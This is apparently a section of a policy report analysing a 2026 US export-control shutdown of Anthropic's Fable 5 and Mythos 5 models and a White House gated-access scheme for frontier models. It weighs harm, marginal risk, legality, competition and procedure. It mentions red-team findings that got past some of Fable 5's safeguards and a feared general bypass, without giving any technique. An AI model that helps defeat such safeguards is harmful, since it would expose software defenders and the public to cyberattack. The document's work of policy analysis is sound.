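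One customer, a San Jose start-up called Legion that makes software for drafting legal documents, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Legion employs Canadians who work from Canada, according to News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

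### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on early access to powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

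*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which companies got access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as existing practice and says that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar scheme, now require government approval. Quartz (2026), citing the same CNBC report, describes the programme as a plan. The difference matters because a plan might never have taken effect.

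Officials deny that they run an approval system, and the White House responded to CNBC's report by calling participation "voluntary". But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI also received its request in the same month that the government had forced a competitor's model off the market. A company in that position could legally refuse, but it would have good reason to worry about the consequences.

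The framework that the White House completed in early August adds some detail to the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

### The case for the government

Much of the government's case comes from Anthropic's own statements. The company writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 from using those abilities. Anthropic had also acknowledged that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that somebody would probably find a general way past them one day. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought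 that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

When officials hear within days of a launch that a competent team has got past part of a model's safeguards, they don't know how much further the next team will get. A model can return to sale after three weeks, but stolen hospital records can't be recovered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's explanation that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Such a delay can be justified because it gives the government time to finish a specific task.

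Officials also say they tried something milder. David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated the weakness and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (account in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This fits a Politico report, relayed by Bove, that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

Secrecy has a reasonable explanation too. Officials may have known that a particular foreign group was already trying to defeat the safeguards, and might have exposed an informant by saying so. A detailed public explanation of the weakness would have helped other attackers find it.

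For GPT-5.6, the government can argue that it knows things OpenAI doesn't, such as which water companies foreign hackers have already broken into. A developer that chooses its own partners may also favor its largest customers over the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the executive order mentions.

This is a respectable case for doing something quickly on 12 June. It doesn't follow that the order Commerce wrote was a good one.

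### Harm and marginal risk

Commerce never published a statement of the harm it feared. Its letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic, and by that evening officials had offered only verbal evidence. Sacks says the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", whereas Anthropic says it gave access to routine defensive work. Both are interested parties, so the test results matter more than either description.

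Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It also reports that it tested eight other models on the one exploit and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that an American export order can't stop.

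If this is right, the behaviour in Amazon's report posed almost no marginal risk. In the earlier formula's terms, nearly all the misuse could move to another model ($s$ close to 1) and succeed just as often there ($q = 1$). Somebody other than Anthropic should repeat the test, because Anthropic had an interest in the result: it wanted to get its model back on sale and protect its share listing. Repeating the test would be easy, since the other models are available and Amazon has the report.

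But Anthropic's comparison doesn't address the stronger version of the government's worry. Officials may have cared less about the flaws in the report than about what the report implied for the rest of the safeguards. If attackers could get past all the safeguards, they would have Mythos 5, which had no equal substitute.

The break-even method shows how likely that would need to be. Suppose Fable 5 was worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the models they fell back on. Eighteen days without it then cost $0.6 billion. Suppose also that a general bypass would create a 2 percent chance of the $500 billion attack used in earlier examples. If the shutdown lowered the chance of a general bypass by $b$, it was worthwhile when

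$$b \times 0.02 \times 500 > 0.6$$

with the money in billions. The shutdown therefore had to lower that chance by more than 6 percentage points. These figures are hypothetical, but they put the disagreement in the right place. Someone who thinks a general bypass was imminent can reasonably support the shutdown, while someone who thinks it was years away can't.

News Anyway relays a report that, four days before the order, a team leader at the UK's AI Security Institute said the team had made "substantial progress" towards a general bypass. That would be the most serious evidence in the case, but it is third-hand. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a general bypass so far, though the public had no access to the model for most of June and couldn't have looked for one then. A pause only postpones the search unless the company or the government uses the time well. The new filter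 deals with one technique, and it isn't public how much the government strengthened its own systems in those weeks.

Commerce's testing body, CAISI, could settle much of this. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic doesn't say when they reached that view. If they thought this about the old safeguards before 12 June, the department ignored its own experts. If they reached that view afterwards, the order may have been a reasonable precaution that later testing showed to be unnecessary.

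There is much less to assess for GPT-5.6. The executive order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" without identifying an attacker or a victim. The NSA may have a good classified estimate of what the model adds beyond GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, but outsiders can't tell. The stated harm therefore fails the test for now, though the actual danger might be large.

### Fit and milder measures

The nationality rule fits the harm badly. Under the order, an American criminal could have used Fable 5 but a security engineer at a British hospital could not. Anthropic also lost the help of foreign employees who might have repaired the safeguards. Transformer argues that the government wanted the model off the market for everybody and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve it. That seems likely, since an official told Axios that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause. If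 so, the shutdown fits its purpose better, but Commerce used a rule about foreigners to remove the model for everyone.

The legal authority has the same problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela but applied it to people from every country. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. The essay also questions whether answering a customer's question counts as exporting a model, because the customer never receives the model. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members apparently thought existing law didn't clearly cover it.

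Including Mythos 5 is the hardest part to defend. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 already went only to trusted partners, who were using it to defend software against attack. If officials wanted to keep Fable 5 locked while defenders caught up, taking away the defenders' best tool for two weeks worked against that goal. Commerce could have had a separate reason, such as doubts about a foreign Glasswing partner, but then it could have removed that partner.

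Commerce had several milder options for Fable 5. When the model's filter blocks a request, Anthropic already sends that request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Commerce could have told the company to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until the review was over, which would have inconvenienced programmers but left Fable 5 available to lawyers and translators. It could also have given Anthropic three days to produce a better filter. The dispute ended with a stricter filter, so the government evidently found this kind of remedy acceptable by 30 June.

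Whether the order was necessary depends mostly on what happened before it. If Anthropic refused to make a reasonable repair by a reasonable date, as Sacks implies, officials had tried the milder measure of requesting a repair, and it had failed. If officials only asked the company to withdraw the whole model, they hadn't tried that milder measure. Emails or meeting notes from that week would probably show which account is right.

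The request to OpenAI does better on this test because gated access is milder than a ban and suits a model that may be useful for finding flaws. How well it fits depends on who was on the list and whether it had an end date.

### Who gained

In the short run, the Fable 5 order helped Anthropic's rivals, most obviously OpenAI and Google. For eighteen days, a customer who wanted the strongest available model had to go to another company or settle for Opus 4.8. Kahn adds that the order could have made investors less keen on Anthropic's planned share listing while OpenAI was preparing its own.

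Competitors' gain was probably modest. Opus 4.8 was good enough to keep many customers, and moving a business to another supplier for less than three weeks is rarely worth the trouble. OpenAI soon had to limit its own new model. Developers behind Anthropic gained some time to catch up, but eighteen days is about 15 percent of a four-month gap, and they would have gained that much only if Anthropic's own research had stopped completely. Weekly usage figures from the cloud companies that sell several developers' models would allow a much better estimate.

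Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone, so Legion's competitors that had built products on it lost it too, whether or not they employed Canadians. This weakens the argument in Legion's complaint, reported by TechSpot, that the company could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. Only competitors that had built on GPT-5.5 or another model gained. Customers may conclude that they should use several suppliers, which would help smaller developers, or that they should avoid any supplier the government dislikes.

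The access lists are more worrying for competition because they can last. A security company with Mythos 5 can find flaws that an excluded competitor misses, and it can sell that advantage for as long as the list stays closed. The approval of 26 June covered only American organisations, so foreign competitors had to wait. A government list could at least keep Anthropic and OpenAI from deciding which competitors get access, as Congress did with drug makers. But an excluded company needs to know the criteria and be able to appeal, and it can do neither while the criteria remain secret.

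Large developers also gain from taking part. Linklaters lists a say in choosing the trusted partners among the advantages for participants. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy that the covered models, the thresholds and the list of partners are secret. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that in August officials were considering extending the framework to open models. The extension need not amount to a ban, because a developer can submit an open model for review before publishing it. But the wait would be harder for a start-up than for a large developer, and the start-up would also have to arrange secure storage.

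Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is sensible, since its first criterion is marginal risk, or how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, and Anthropic has invited other developers to join. But Anthropic also offers to contribute evaluations that the government can "apply across the field". If officials adopt the scale unchanged, some of the largest companies in the industry will have written the test for when a smaller rival's model has to come off the market.

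### Amazon and the earlier quarrel

Amazon's part could raise suspicion because it develops its own models and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the weakness. Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers wrote the report. However, News Anyway's account of the conversation with Bessent is third-hand, and none of these accounts says that Jassy asked for a shutdown.

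Amazon also had a lot to lose from a shutdown. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, so a shutdown could reduce both the value of its stake and its sales. A company that reports a problem at its own expense is more credible than one that reports a rival. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is evidence that Amazon acted but hardly any that it intended to turn policy to its advantage. Amazon's report is weak evidence of capture and fairly good evidence that the problem existed, but it does not show how dangerous the problem was.

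The government's own hostility toward Anthropic is a stronger reason for suspicion. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company insisted on limiting the Pentagon's use of them for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. When the company sued, a White House spokesperson called it "radical left, woke", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the penalties on Anthropic.

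On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She wrote that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). The government will probably fight the ruling, and an appeals court has not yet decided a related case.

Lin's finding is good evidence that senior officials were willing to use a security label to punish this company. It is weaker evidence about the Fable 5 order, because a different department issued that order for a different reason. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but that doesn't show he caused it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is more telling. That would be odd if officials were worried only about the flaws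 described in Amazon's report, but it makes sense if they were worried about Mythos 5.

Other facts suggest that the order wasn't meant as punishment. The government had first asked for a voluntary pause. It lifted the order after eighteen days, although a longer ban would have hurt Anthropic far more, and it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same month. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, wrote at the time that he couldn't tell whether he was seeing a campaign against the company or extreme caution about security. Given what has come out since, caution seems more likely to be the main reason. Hostility may still explain why officials gave the company so little notice and evidence. The department's internal messages could overturn this judgement.

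If hostility played a part, the usual theory of capture doesn't explain it. In Stigler's example, airlines wanted the state to keep newcomers out. Here the state may have hurt one established company because it disliked what that company said, and other established companies benefited without having to ask.

Industry influence on the executive order is better documented. White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in the spring, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, attended a later briefing with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the order's approach.

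BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, that some industry officials pushed for 14, and that the signed order allows 30. The change went in the direction those officials wanted, and their industry benefits from it. But the shorter wait helps every covered developer, small ones most of all, so if industry influence caused the change, it was corrosive influence. Whether the public lost depends on whether testers need more than 30 days, a technical question that can't be settled from BGR's comparison or the order.

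### Procedure

The Fable 5 order fails nearly every part of the procedure test. Commerce had published no criteria beforehand and gave no specific reasons in its letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. By all accounts, the order set no end date. Anthropic had no quick way to appeal to anyone outside the department. Under the timetable for emergency appeals in aviation, it could have had an outside ruling by about 17 June on whether the matter was urgent.

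The courts were too slow to help. Legion took eleven days to file its suit, and the government lifted the order a week later. Anthropic knew most about the evidence but wasn't a party to the case, and it had government contracts and a share listing to think about. A restriction this short will rarely reach a judgment, so the government can use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She is right about the risk, although her firm sells advice on export controls.

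Urgency excuses some of this, since nobody could expect a public consultation on a Friday evening. But officials could have written down the harm, the test result and an expiry date in an hour, and shown the secret part to an Anthropic employee or lawyer with security clearance. They had also known for months that models of this kind were coming, because they had been drafting an executive order about them.

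The early-access scheme does a little better. The 30-day limit protects developers from an endless review, and the order makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count. The choice of partners is much less clear. In August, it wasn't even certain whether a foreign government could become one, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

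Officials defend the framework's secrecy on national security grounds and say it is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours lighter regulation, accepts that there may be good reasons to keep the benchmark classified but sees none for hiding how the programme works. He's right, because knowing how to apply for partner status or how long a reply takes wouldn't help a developer cheat on the benchmark. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, and its contents could change several of the findings below.

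| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | GPT-5.6 and the access lists | Missing fact that could change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm and evidence | Plausible danger, but no public statement of the harm | A category of ability, with no specific harm | Classified intelligence about an attack; CAISI's results and their dates |
| Marginal risk | Almost none from the reported behaviour, on Anthropic's evidence; possibly large if a general bypass was near | Unknown | An independent repeat of Anthropic's comparison; the UK institute's findings; the NSA's benchmark scores |
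| Fit | Poor, particularly for Mythos 5 | Potentially good | A separate reason for restricting Mythos 5; the list of partners and how officials chose them |
| Milder alternatives | Probably available | Already milder than a ban | What officials asked Anthropic to do before 12 June, and by when |
| Competition | A small, temporary gain for rival developers | A possibly lasting gain for firms on the lists | Weekly usage by model; applications that officials refused |
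| Influence | Little sign of capture by Amazon; hostility to Anthropic possible but unproven as the cause | Developers helped to shape the order and may have shortened the review | Commerce's internal messages; Amazon's communications with officials; drafts of the order |
| Procedure | Fails, with some allowance for urgency | Weak, apart from the 30-day limit | The unpublished framework; a way for excluded companies to appeal |
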